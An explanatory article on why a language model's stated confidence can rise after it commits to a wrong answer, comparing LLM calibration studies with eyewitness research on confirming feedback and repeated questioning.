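# Why stated model confidence can rise after a model commits to a wrong answer

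## What it means for a model's confidence to rise

Users can ask a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, how sure it is of an answer, and it will give a figure. That figure can change during a conversation, and it sometimes rises after a wrong answer even though nothing in the conversation supports the answer. Forensic psychologists know a similar pattern from eyewitnesses, who may grow surer of an identification after making it. Research on language models is more recent, and its results are mixed.

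Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers Sydney. The user asks how sure it is, and the model states 70%. The user then asks for an explanation or says the answer is wrong. The model keeps its answer but now states 85%, although it has looked nothing up and the user has offered no fact in Sydney's favour. The increase might come from the model's own answer, which is now part of its input, from chance variation, or from the length of the conversation. A researcher cannot separate these causes using one exchange, and averaging over many exchanges can separate them only if the researcher has set up the right comparisons.

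### Three measures of confidence

The 70% and the 85% are stated confidence, the certainty a model reports in words or as a number when asked. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected it by giving a model an answer and requesting a number from 0 to 100; in a second version, the model first reasoned step by step. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) altered a model's internal activity to study how the model arrives at the number. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) notes that stated confidence is the only measure available for many widely used systems, because outsiders have no access to the internal probabilities.

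Token probability comes from those internal numbers. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The token probability of an answer is the probability the model gives to the tokens in that answer. For a multiple-choice question, researchers use the probability of a single letter. Longer answers need an adjustment, because multiplying many probabilities makes every long answer look improbable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, average the logarithms of the token probabilities and take the exponential of the result. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 then scores 0.6, the square root of 0.36.

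A token probability depends on wording as well as content. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and a longer form of the same name, even though both are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided that ambiguity by having models choose among lettered options. For open questions, they introduced a self-evaluation probability called P(True). The researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model gives to "true". Kadavath and colleagues found that this task was harder when the proposed answer was the model's own, since models tend to find their own answers more plausible.

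The three measures can disagree. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared them in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After a request to answer again, stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, token probability rose by 0.14, and P(True) changed by less than 0.01. A claim that confidence rose therefore has to specify the measure.

### Confidence against accuracy

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard example of a calibrated system, which gets 80 of 100 predictions right when its confidence in each is 0.8. Because calibration applies to groups of answers, a single wrong answer at 70% confidence isn't evidence of miscalibration; three in ten such answers should be wrong. A system is miscalibrated if, for example, its answers at 85% confidence are right only 60%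 of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the mismatch into one number. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, and |*B*<sub>m</sub>| is the number of answers in bin *m*. For each bin, acc is the share of answers that are right and conf is the average confidence.

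Suppose the model gets 60% of questions like the one about Australia right and states 70% confidence on all of them. They form one bin, and the ECE is 0.10. If the conversation raises its stated confidence to 85% without changing the answers, the ECE rises to 0.25. If the set also includes an equal number of easier questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time and where its stated confidence stays at 95%, the ECE for the whole set is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 before the conversation and 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15 after it, so including the easier questions halves the increase.

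The measure has other weaknesses. It depends on the number of bins, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out, and a model that is nearly always right can get a deceptively low score by stating high confidence everywhere. ECE also doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. When a user in Tran's experiment rejected Qwen2.5-7B's answer and proposed a false one, the ECE of the model's stated confidence improved from 0.50 to 0.38, but its average confidence remained too low. It was 0.28 against an accuracy of 0.59 before the user's challenge and 0.10 against an accuracy of 0.44 afterwards, so the overall shortfall was, if anything, slightly larger.

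### Four events between two reports

What happens between the first confidence figure and the second matters as much as the choice of measure. The model may give an answer, explain it, have it confirmed or have it challenged. These events are easy to confuse, but each adds different material to the model's context.

A model commits to an answer only in the sense that the answer remains in the text it processes whenever it writes. Kadavath and colleagues remark that in their set-up a model could not distinguish text it had written from text a third party had supplied. Researchers can therefore run experiments that would be impossible with a person, such as deleting the answer and asking again, or replacing it with a different one.

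When a model explains its answer, it adds more of its own text, most of which is likely to favour that answer. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, used requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", which add no new facts and express neither approval nor doubt. Explaining an answer already given also differs from reasoning before answering. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had models reason before choosing an option, so their results show how reasoning affects confidence but are only indirect evidence of what happens when a model defends an earlier choice.

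When a user who knows the answer says "yes, that's correct," that is evidence, and the model's confidence should rise. Tran sent this message after right and wrong answers alike, which made it worthless as evidence, but the model had no way to detect this. A rise in confidence after false confirmation can therefore be a reasonable response to a misleading message, but this doesn't justify a rise after a neutral request to elaborate.

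A challenge doubts or contradicts the model's answer, and its effect depends greatly on whether it offers another answer. On 200 trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B began with 119 right answers and 81 wrong ones. In Tran's count, a bare "I think that's wrong" led the model to change 71 of the right answers to wrong ones and correct 12 of the wrong ones. When the challenge included the correct answer, the model corrected 65. A plain request to answer again led it to change 5 right answers to wrong ones and correct none, though the request told it not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. With the shorter message "Again, briefly", it changed 12 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 4 wrong ones.

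### Kept answers, switched answers and a misleading average

After any of these events, the model either keeps its first answer (a kept answer) or replaces it (a switched answer). If it keeps Sydney and goes from 70% to 85%, its confidence in Sydney has risen. If it switches to Canberra and states 85%, that figure is its confidence in Canberra, and its confidence in Sydney has fallen sharply.

A model can become more confident whether it keeps its answer or changes it. In the debates between two models in *CRAwDAD* (2025), a model that gave in to its opponent usually became considerably more confident in the new answer, while a model that defended its own answer lost no confidence. Only the second result concerns commitment, and it is weaker evidence than a rise in confidence would be. A model that switches confidently may also be wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that in 23.7% of conversations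 where token probability had risen after a persuasive message, the model had moved from a right answer to a wrong one. A model can also switch from one wrong answer to another. In one experiment in *The Civilization Framework* (2026), models received a false value that they had limited means of checking. Of 141 answers that were already wrong, 64 changed to the false value, 14 became right and 63 stayed wrong in some other way.

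Separating the questions where the model changed its answer from those where it kept the same one can reverse a finding. Fu and colleagues found that reasoning before answering lowered GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.13 to 0.11. But on the questions where the model chose the same option with or without reasoning, the ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.09.

Looking only at kept answers also introduces a selection effect. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers, five at 60% confidence and five at 90%, for an average of 75%. When challenged, it drops the first five and keeps the others at 90%. Average confidence in the kept answers is now 15 points above the starting average, only because the low-confidence answers are no longer counted.

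Suppose also that the model states 80% confidence in each of its five new answers. Its average confidence in all ten current answers is then 85%, again higher than at the start. But its confidence in the ten original answers has fallen. If the model's figures are consistent, each answer it dropped can have at most 20%, so the average for the original ten is at most 55%. The researcher could therefore report 90%, 85% or at most 55% for the same conversation, depending on which answers are averaged.

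Models tend to drop the answers they are least confident in. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), a study of repeated persuasion, models were more likely to give up answers that started with low confidence, and the answers they kept through every round had high confidence throughout. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found the same relation using token probability. A study that compares the average confidence of the kept answers with the starting average of all the answers will therefore usually find a rise, even if commitment has no effect.

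An average can also hide opposite changes in confidence. In Tran's data, P(True) changed by −0.003 on average after a challenge that supplied the correct answer. It rose by 0.148 where the answer went from wrong to right, and fell by 0.411 where the scoring program recorded a change from right to wrong. Most of those recorded changes were scoring errors, but that doesn't affect the measured fall in P(True).

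### Comparisons a sound test needs

To show that commitment raises confidence in wrong answers, a researcher has to ask the same question again without showing the model its first answer. Models answer with some randomness, so their stated confidence varies from run to run. Harshavardhan measured this variation by asking each question five times in fresh conversations. For the three models tested, average stated confidence changed by between −0.006 and +0.002 from the first run to the last, so a shift of several points within a conversation would stand out.

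The same control shows a weakness in that study. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 across the fresh runs, which Harshavardhan interprets as a natural improvement that conversation suppresses. But nothing carries over from one fresh conversation to the next, so the order of the runs can't affect the results. Stated confidence barely changed, which suggests that the drop came from the accuracy scores, and these were based on only 15 questions per model in this condition. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues used a stricter control that keeps the second prompt but hides the model's first answer from it.

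A longer conversation can also change a model's measured confidence. Zhang, Yang and colleagues added filler to guessing games, in the form of an exchange confirming only that a hint was valid. In a game about cities, P(True) then rose by 5.6 points on average, and by 14.6 points for the largest Qwen model. In a version of twenty questions, it fell by 3.9 points on average. Stated confidence mostly changed little. Without a filler condition, a researcher using P(True) could mistake the effect of a longer conversation for an effect of commitment.

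Wrong answers also need to be analyzed separately from right ones. A model that re-examines its answers well should become more confident in the right ones and less confident in the wrong ones, and an average over both groups can't show whether this happens. Fu and colleagues separated the two and found that reasoning raised token probability on both, with a larger rise on wrong answers. Among wrong answers alone, the informative measure is the change in confidence. Calibration helps little there because accuracy is zero by definition, so any confidence above zero counts as too high.

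That change must be measured on the same items before and after. Comparing the model's confidence in each kept answer with its earlier confidence in that answer removes the false rise in the ten-answer example, but leaves out the answers the model gave up. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues avoided this gap by tracking confidence in the model's first choice, whether or not it was also the final choice.

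Asking a model for its confidence can change the figure it gives later. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* found that requesting a confidence score with each answer made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. An early "70%" also stays in the conversation, where it may influence the later figure. A researcher can avoid this by asking for the first figure in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy, so that the original continues without the question or the answer.

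## How witnesses become surer after identifying someone

In a standard eyewitness experiment, psychologists film or stage a crime, show every witness a lineup that leaves out the culprit, and then vary what witnesses hear next. Everyone who picks a person from such a lineup is wrong. Because witnesses are grouped at random, if one group ends up much surer than another, the likely cause is what its members heard.

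The best-known finding is that witnesses become much more confident after someone tells them they chose correctly. Fewer experiments have tested witnesses who are told they were wrong, or who are told nothing and keep answering questions, and those results vary more.

### Telling a mistaken witness "Good"

Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published the first test of this kind in 1998. As Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) recount in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, 352 participants watched security footage of a gunman entering a Target store, then tried to identify him from five photographs, none of which showed him. After they chose, the experimenter told some of them, "Good. You identified the actual suspect", and made no comment to the rest about their choice. A little later, all of them answered questions like those a witness faces at trial: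 how certain they had been when they made the identification, how good a view they had of the gunman's face, how much attention they had paid to it, and how willing they would be to testify.

Researchers call the experimenter's remark post-identification feedback, meaning information a witness receives after a lineup choice that suggests the choice was right or wrong. Witnesses who heard the confirming remark said they were more certain than those who heard nothing. They also remembered having a better view and paying closer attention, and were more willing to testify.

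Witnesses rated how certain they had been when they picked the photograph, which was before the experimenter commented on their choice. A witness who feels surer now, after hearing "Good" from someone who seems to know the answer, is responding to evidence, much like a model whose user says "yes, that's correct". But the remark can't change how certain the witness was earlier or how clearly the film showed the gunman's face, so higher ratings on those questions are errors of memory.

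*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003), a later study, gives the size of the effect in percentage points. In the experiment, 253 students watched a one-minute film of a man on a roof who drops an object down an air shaft and runs. The experimenter then told each student that the man had planted a bomb and asked the student to find him among six photographs, none of which showed him. Anyone who hesitated got some encouragement to choose. One group then heard "Good, you identified the actual suspect", a second heard that the actual suspect was a different number in the lineup, and a third heard only the number they had picked. Some students got the remark and the questions immediately, while others got one or both 48 hours later.

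| Remark after the choice | Remark and questions immediately | Remark immediately, questions after 48 hours | Remark and questions after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 64% | 76% | 71% |
| None | 37% | 44% | 44% (same group) |
| Disconfirming | 49% | 45% | 37% |

The table gives the average certainty that witnesses remembered having had. Across the different timings, the confirming remark goes with an average of 70.3% and silence with 40.5%, a gap of about 30 points. To compare gaps between studies that use different scales, psychologists divide the difference between two group averages by *s*, the standard deviation of the ratings within the groups:

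$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{feedback}}-\bar{x}_{\text{no feedback}}}{s}$$

Here *s* was about 25 points, which gives a *d* of 1.19. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Among witnesses who heard the confirming remark, 23% remembered being at least 90% certain, compared with 2% of those who heard nothing. A third of that 23% claimed complete certainty.

The main analysis behind these figures used one rating from each witness. Witnesses whose choice was confirmed remembered being more certain than those whose choice was not, but the analysis did not track whether any individual's rating rose from a first report to a second. Because witnesses were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to read the gap as an increase. In a conversation with a language model, researchers instead measure the change in confidence from before to after.

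### The size of the effect across studies

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have confirmed the effect. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) combined 20 tests involving over 2,400 witnesses. Confirming feedback had large effects on most measures, including how certain witnesses said they were, how good a view they reported and how much attention they said they had paid. The effects were smaller on questions with a factual answer, such as how long the culprit was in view, and when disconfirming feedback was compared with no feedback.

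Nancy Steblay, Wells and Amy Douglass published the second meta-analysis in 2014, with about 7,000 participants from the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia. The National Academies' slides *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* list its effect sizes for confirming feedback. The effect size (*d*) is 0.98 for both certainty and willingness to testify, 0.90 for having a good basis for the identification, 0.86 for how easy the identification was, 0.58 for how good the view was and 0.48 for how much attention the witness paid. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.98 means that the average witness who got confirmation remembered more certainty than about 84% of the witnesses who got none. For attention, the share is about 68%.

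The effects on view and attention, classed as large in 2006, are therefore medium in the later figures. The effect is strongest for questions about the choice itself and weaker for questions about what the witness saw or did beforehand.

In *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, Smalarz (2015) reports another result from the 2014 meta-analysis. Among mistaken witnesses, 6% of those who received no feedback remembered being at least 80% certain, compared with 29% of those who received confirming feedback. This nearly fivefold increase is about what a *d* of 0.98 would produce. If 6% of a bell curve lies above a threshold and the whole curve moves up by 0.98 standard deviations, about 28% will lie above it.

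Lebensfeld and Smalarz list studies that also found the effect outside the usual student samples, in children, older adults and witnesses to real, serious crimes. Its exact size is uncertain, partly because the 2014 figures come from published articles, and experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. Wells, who helped discover the effect, also co-wrote the second meta-analysis, though its data came from ten laboratories.

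### When the witness hears that the choice was wrong

Disconfirming feedback is the closest parallel to a user challenging a model's answer. The experimenter usually names another member of the lineup as the real suspect, which is more like a user suggesting a different answer than one just saying "I think that's wrong". The witness also has no chance to switch, and the later question is always about certainty in the original choice.

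In the 1998 experiments, telling witnesses they were wrong lowered the certainty they remembered, though by less than the confirming remark raised it. In the 2003 experiment, it had no reliable effect. Wells and colleagues describe the 2003 result as a negative tendency that fell short of significance, which is right for the nine questions other than certainty, taken together (*d* = 0.24). But in the table, witnesses who were told they were wrong remembered being 43.7% certain on average, about three points more than those who were told nothing (*d* = 0.13).

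Most of that difference comes from the witnesses who answered immediately, among whom the contradicted group averaged 49% and the comparison group 37%. This 12-point gap is weak evidence that contradiction makes people defend their choice, because its standard error is nearly 7 points, with about 28 witnesses in each group, and it didn't recur in the delayed groups. When the remark came immediately and the questions two days later, the averages were 45% and 44%. When both came after two days, contradicted witnesses remembered less certainty, 37% against 44%. Disconfirming feedback probably had little effect on certainty in this experiment, in either direction.

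Other experiments found a decrease. In *When Snitches Corroborate* (Erickson, Lampinen and colleagues, 2016), an accomplice walked into a laboratory room and stole a laptop in front of a participant who expected a study of persuasion. Participants then chose from a lineup without the thief. Two days later the experimenter telephoned and said that the police exercise had traced the laptop to a buyer. Depending on the version, the buyer had named the woman the participant picked, the buyer had named someone else, the woman the participant picked had confessed, or the buyer had refused to identify anyone.

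On a scale from 1 to 7, average certainty was 3.79 after the disconfirming call and 4.13 after the call that gave no name. That difference was not significant by itself, but witnesses who got the disconfirming call scored significantly lower than every other group on a combined measure of certainty and the related questions. Their willingness to testify averaged 2.44, compared with 3.38 for those who heard no name.

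The same experiment found no significant confirming effect. Certainty was 4.41 when the buyer named the participant's choice and 4.76 when that woman had confessed, but neither figure was significantly above the 4.13 of the group that heard no name. Erickson and colleagues suggest that their witnesses may have had strong memories of the thief, so a remark could have little influence on them. That is hard to reconcile with the group that heard no name rating their attention to the thief's face at 2.94 out of 7. The two-day wait doesn't obviously explain the result either, since Wells and colleagues found a large effect after the same delay. Sample size may be a better explanation. The gap between the confession group and the group that heard no name is nearly half a standard deviation, and an experiment with roughly 50 people in each of four groups can easily miss an effect of that size.

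Hearing about another witness's choice can raise or lower a witness's confidence. In 1994, Elizabeth Luus and Wells had pairs of people watch a staged theft, separated them for the lineup, and then told some of them about the other's choice. Witnesses who heard that the other person had picked the same photograph became more certain than those who heard nothing, and witnesses who heard of a different pick became less certain. Elin Skagerberg later found the same pattern among witnesses who discussed their choices directly.

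Many witnesses change their answer when they are allowed to. Lisa Hasel and Saul Kassin staged a laptop theft and, at a second session, told some participants that a person they had not picked had confessed. About 61% of them switched to the confessor. Of the participants who had first picked nobody and were then told that a particular person had confessed, half chose that person. An experiment that asks only about the original choice would miss these switches and record the witnesses' doubt only as lower certainty, if at all.

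Researchers haven't settled why contradiction has a weaker effect than confirmation. Erickson and colleagues mention that the result may depend on how the experimenter words the remark. Wells and colleagues point to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one knew the outcome all along. In a study of reactions to the new euro currency, people showed this bias mostly when they favoured the outcome. Witnesses may likewise revise their memories more readily when they hear the good news that they picked the right man than when they hear they picked the wrong one. Witnesses who heard nothing averaged about 40%, which left room for lower ratings, so the scale's lower limit can't explain the weaker effect.

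The large rise in confidence found in eyewitness studies is therefore a parallel for a user telling a model it is right, and gives no reason to expect a model to grow surer when told it is wrong. The evidence on contradicted witnesses suggests that their confidence either falls modestly or does not clearly change.

### Mistaken witnesses gain more than accurate ones

All the witnesses in the original experiment were wrong, so it couldn't show how the same remark affects someone who picked the real culprit. Bradfield, Wells and Elizabeth Olson tested this in 2002 by giving some witnesses a lineup with the culprit in it and others a lineup without him. Confirming feedback raised remembered certainty in both groups, but more among the mistaken witnesses. As a result, certainty became a poorer guide to accuracy. The correlation between the two was .58 without feedback and .37 with it, so the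 share of variation they had in common (the square of the correlation) fell from 34% to 14%.

Lebensfeld and Smalarz repeated the comparison with 128 witnesses. Their film showed a man swapping bags with another passenger at an airport check-in, and the confirming remark was "Good job! You got the guy". Mistaken witnesses recalled being 51% certain on average without the remark and 66% with it. For accurate witnesses, the averages were 75% and 84%. The increase was again larger among the mistaken, by about 7 points, but the difference between the two increases was not significant, which they note departs from most earlier findings. This result barely contradicts those findings, because with about 32 witnesses in each group, the standard error of the 7-point difference is also about 7 points. The experiment therefore could not have distinguished a real difference of this size from no difference.

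The remark still harmed calibration. Half of these witnesses were right, but their average remembered certainty was 63% without feedback and 75% with it, which was 13 and 25 points too high. The increase took the mistaken witnesses' certainty further from the truth, although it happened to bring the accurate witnesses' certainty closer.

Other people then act on the inflated confidence. In a 2014 experiment, Laura Smalarz and Wells filmed accurate and mistaken witnesses testifying, then showed the films to other participants, who judged whether each identification was correct. These evaluators believed 70% of accurate witnesses and 36% of mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback, but about 63% of each group when the witnesses had heard confirming feedback. Lebensfeld and Smalarz found a milder effect, with belief in mistaken witnesses rising from 33% to 57% while belief in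 accurate ones stayed near 70%. The experiment in Smalarz's dissertation did not find that feedback made evaluators worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, so the effect on evaluators is less certain than the effect on witnesses.

### Where the reported certainty comes from

Wells and Bradfield's 1999 explanation is that most witnesses have no stored record of their certainty. Someone studying a row of photographs is thinking about faces and doesn't usually register a thought such as "I am 40% sure". When asked later how certain they were, witnesses have to work out an answer from whatever is available, and the experimenter's remark is recent, clear and relevant. They reason that someone who picked the right man must have been fairly sure and had a decent view of him.

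If that is correct, feedback should affect a witness's memory of past certainty at least as much as it affects present certainty. Carolyn Semmler, Neil Brewer and Wells tested this by giving witnesses confirming feedback, then asking some how confident they had been at the time of the identification and others how confident they were now. Those rating their past confidence averaged 74.4, and those rating their present confidence averaged 72.5. The first group had reason to give a lower figure, since the feedback came after the moment they were rating, but they did not. They seem to have used their present confidence to judge how confident they had been earlier.

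Witnesses are also poor judges of whether the remark affected them, as one would expect if they had no earlier certainty to compare with. In the 2003 experiment, 65% of those who heard the confirming remark denied that it had influenced their certainty rating. Among all the witnesses who denied any influence, certainty averaged 6.7 out of 10 after confirming feedback and 4.1 after disconfirming feedback. The gap was similar among those who admitted an influence, with averages of 7.6 and 4.7. Lebensfeld and Smalarz pressed their witnesses harder, in a mock cross-examination. All 64 who had received feedback remembered it, and 50 conceded that it had or might have affected their certainty. The 14 who denied this averaged 79% certainty, compared with 74% for those who conceded it and 63% for witnesses who had received no feedback.

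Politeness doesn't easily explain why witnesses gave more confident answers after an experimenter seemed pleased with their choice. In the films by Lebensfeld and Smalarz, the witnesses were talking to a second experimenter, who did not know what the first had said. Evaluators still found mistaken witnesses who had received feedback more believable than those who had not.

Another rival explanation is that witnesses do remember how certain they were, but the remark temporarily blocks access to that memory. Paul Windschitl found a similar effect with faces in 1996. Misleading labels made people wrongly recognise new faces when he tested them immediately but not 48 hours later, presumably because the suggestion faded faster than the original memory. If feedback works the same way, its effect should shrink when witnesses answer questions two days after the remark. Wells and colleagues found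 no such recovery. Witnesses who heard confirmation immediately reported an average certainty of 64% when they answered on the same day and 76% when they answered two days later.

The results on delay also fit poorly with the inference account. Wells and colleagues had expected feedback to have less effect if it arrived two days late, because witnesses would by then have thought about their identification and formed a view of how sure they had been. But late feedback had about as much effect as immediate feedback. They concluded that witnesses have little or no record of their certainty even after two days, which is a stronger claim than the one they began with. The experiment is weak evidence for that claim because, by their own estimate, it had only a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of delay.

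Better support comes from witnesses who had already formed a judgement. Feedback had much less effect on witnesses who had first spent three minutes thinking privately about their certainty and their view. In the 2003 experiment, witnesses who had rated their certainty on the first day gave nearly the same rating two days later, with correlations between .85 and .94. People seem able to recall a judgement once the question has made them form one.

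Steve Charman and Wells later refined the account, proposing that witnesses weigh the feedback against an inner sense of recognition. The feedback adds little when that sense is strong, but largely decides the witness's answer when it is weak. This would explain why feedback raises confidence more in mistaken witnesses than in accurate ones, since mistaken witnesses picked someone they hadn't seen and should recognize that person less strongly. It also makes the theory harder to disprove, because a researcher who finds no effect of feedback can always suppose that the witnesses had strong memories, as Erickson and colleagues did.

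Choice-supportive bias, a rise in confidence that comes just from having chosen, can't explain the gap between the groups, because witnesses who heard nothing had also made a choice. It might still have raised everyone's confidence, but the standard experiment can't detect this, since it lacks a group that made no choice.

### Rises when nobody confirms the choice

In the 2003 experiment, the 83 witnesses who answered the questions on the first day answered them again two days later. Their average certainty did not change significantly, with or without feedback, so making a choice and waiting 48 hours was not enough to raise confidence. However, these witnesses may have remembered their first ratings and repeated them, and they had done little with the memory in between. Wells and colleagues remark that a real witness would have told the story to friends and family and wondered about the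 other evidence.

Shaw and McClure (1996), in *Repeated Postevent Questioning Can Lead to Elevated Levels of Eyewitness Confidence*, staged an interruption in a college classroom and then questioned the students about it. They questioned 57 participants once a week for four weeks in the first experiment, and held three sessions over five days in the second. The last session mixed questions the students had answered before with new ones. In both experiments, the students were more confident in their answers to the repeated questions, but those answers were no more accurate.

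In *Eyewitness confidence*, Odinot (2008) describes a test in which 63 students watched a 20-minute television programme about events leading to a car accident. Half of them answered 15 questions about it after one week and again after three weeks. After five weeks, all the students answered those 15 questions and 15 others, and rated their confidence in each piece of information from 1 to 7. They had not rated their confidence before, so they had no earlier ratings to stay consistent with. Practice improved memory, with the practised questions yielding an average of 22.5 correct details, against 15.7 for the others. It also raised confidence in both correct and incorrect answers.

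The increase in confidence for incorrect answers matters most here, and Odinot's counts give little support to the idea that it arose because practised students withheld their least certain guesses, which would raise the average confidence of the remaining answers. If they had done so, "do not know" answers should have been more common for practised questions. Students instead gave that answer 1.5 times on average for practised questions, 2.1 times for unpractised ones and 2.5 times if they had had no practice at all, though these differences were not significant.

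The usual explanation for these results is retrieval fluency. Each time people recall an answer, it comes to mind more easily the next time, and they take the ease as a sign that the answer is right. This happens with wrong answers too, so people grow surer of them with repetition. As in the explanation for feedback, people infer their confidence from a cue when asked for it, but here the cue comes from their own repetition rather than from what someone else told them. Of all the witness findings, this is the nearest to a model that repeats a wrong answer and becomes surer of it. However, the students were recalling details, not defending an identification, and the same treatment may not affect a model the same way. In Tran's conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a request to answer again lowered stated confidence.

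In a second line of research, witnesses prepare to defend their choice. In 1981 Wells, Tamara Ferguson and Rod Lindsay staged a theft in front of unsuspecting people, then asked them to identify the thief from a lineup that did not always include him. A "prosecutor" then warned half the witnesses that a defence lawyer would try to discredit them and catch them in inconsistencies, and told them to rehearse their answers. During cross-examination, all the witnesses stated how confident they were in their identification. Among the mistaken witnesses, those who had prepared were significantly more confident than those who had not.

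The briefing changed several things at once, so this result doesn't prove that defending a wrong answer strengthens belief in it. Rehearsal could have made the answers come more easily, as in the studies of repeated questioning. The warning gave witnesses a motive to appear sure, whatever they felt. And a prosecutor who prepares a witness for court gives that witness a reason to think the identification was correct, since prosecutors don't normally call witnesses who picked the wrong person. If that raised the witnesses' confidence, the result would be an effect of implicit confirming feedback.

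More recent work suggests that even slight signals of confirmation may make witnesses more confident. Lebensfeld and Smalarz cite a 2020 experiment by Smalarz and Wells in which merely asking mistaken witnesses to testify raised their confidence. A smile may have a similar effect. In 2016, Charman and Vanessa Quiroz compared lineups run by people who knew which photograph showed the suspect with lineups run by people who did not. Witnesses who picked an innocent suspect were more confident if the administrator knew, but witnesses who picked someone else or nobody were not. Videotapes showed that the informed administrators were far more likely to smile when a witness chose the suspect. A researcher who wants to show that confidence grows without confirmation has to rule out such signals.

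The remaining candidate is mugshot commitment, in which a witness picks an innocent person from a set of police photographs and then picks the same person at a later lineup. Lebensfeld and Smalarz note that showing a witness the same suspect twice raises the risk of a mistaken identification, and they cite a 2006 review by Kenneth Deffenbacher, Brian Bornstein and Steven Penrod that treats commitment as one of several possible causes. Another is familiarity, where the witness recognises the face at the lineup from the photographs but wrongly connects it with the crime.

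This research mainly measures whom the witness picks, so it shows whether an early choice persists but not whether the witness becomes surer of it. Even the persistence is hard to attribute to commitment. Psychologists can compare witnesses who picked the innocent man's photograph with witnesses who saw it and passed over it, but those who picked him probably thought he looked more like the culprit to begin with, and that resemblance could lead them to pick him again. Psychologists can't randomly assign a witness's sincere choice, though researchers can replace a model's answer with another.

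## What a model's confidence number measures

In the language models whose internal activity researchers have examined so far, the stated confidence figure is a better guide to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right. By reading and altering that activity while a model produces the figure, researchers have found that a confidence signal forms just after the answer, before anyone requests a rating. One account of eyewitness confidence holds that witnesses work out how certain they were only when someone asks, but researchers can't check this directly in people.

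### How well the figure matches accuracy

The first studies asked models single questions with no follow-up. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities models gave to lettered answer options were often well calibrated. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability in models trained to follow instructions, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). Also in 2023, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

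More recent models vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and 2026. Some questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They graded each model with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

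$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored close to that, at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can do worse than the random guesser and still be well calibrated. For example, a model that gets half the questions right and states 50% for all of them is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. That is the worst expected score a calibrated model can get, so Flash-Lite's result does show miscalibration, most of it from overconfidence. The stronger models tended to be underconfident on the unknowable questions, stating 25% even though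 they guessed right more often than that.

GPT-5.6-sol, a later OpenAI model, rarely states low confidence. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it gave 123 answers with a stated confidence from 90 to 100. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but 83% of them were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks about proofs. At the top confidence level, where users are most likely to trust an answer, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008, but most of the other models were badly overconfident.

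A model can overestimate its chances of solving problems and still tend to give higher chances to the ones it solves. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model forecast its chance of resolving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. The forecasts averaged 62%, but the model resolved only nine problems, or 10%. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. This statistic, the AUROC, is 0.5 when a score separates two groups no better than chance and 1 when it separates them perfectly. These were forecasts of success, not confidence in a finished answer, but the distinction between ranking and calibration applies to both.

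### Why training favours confident answers

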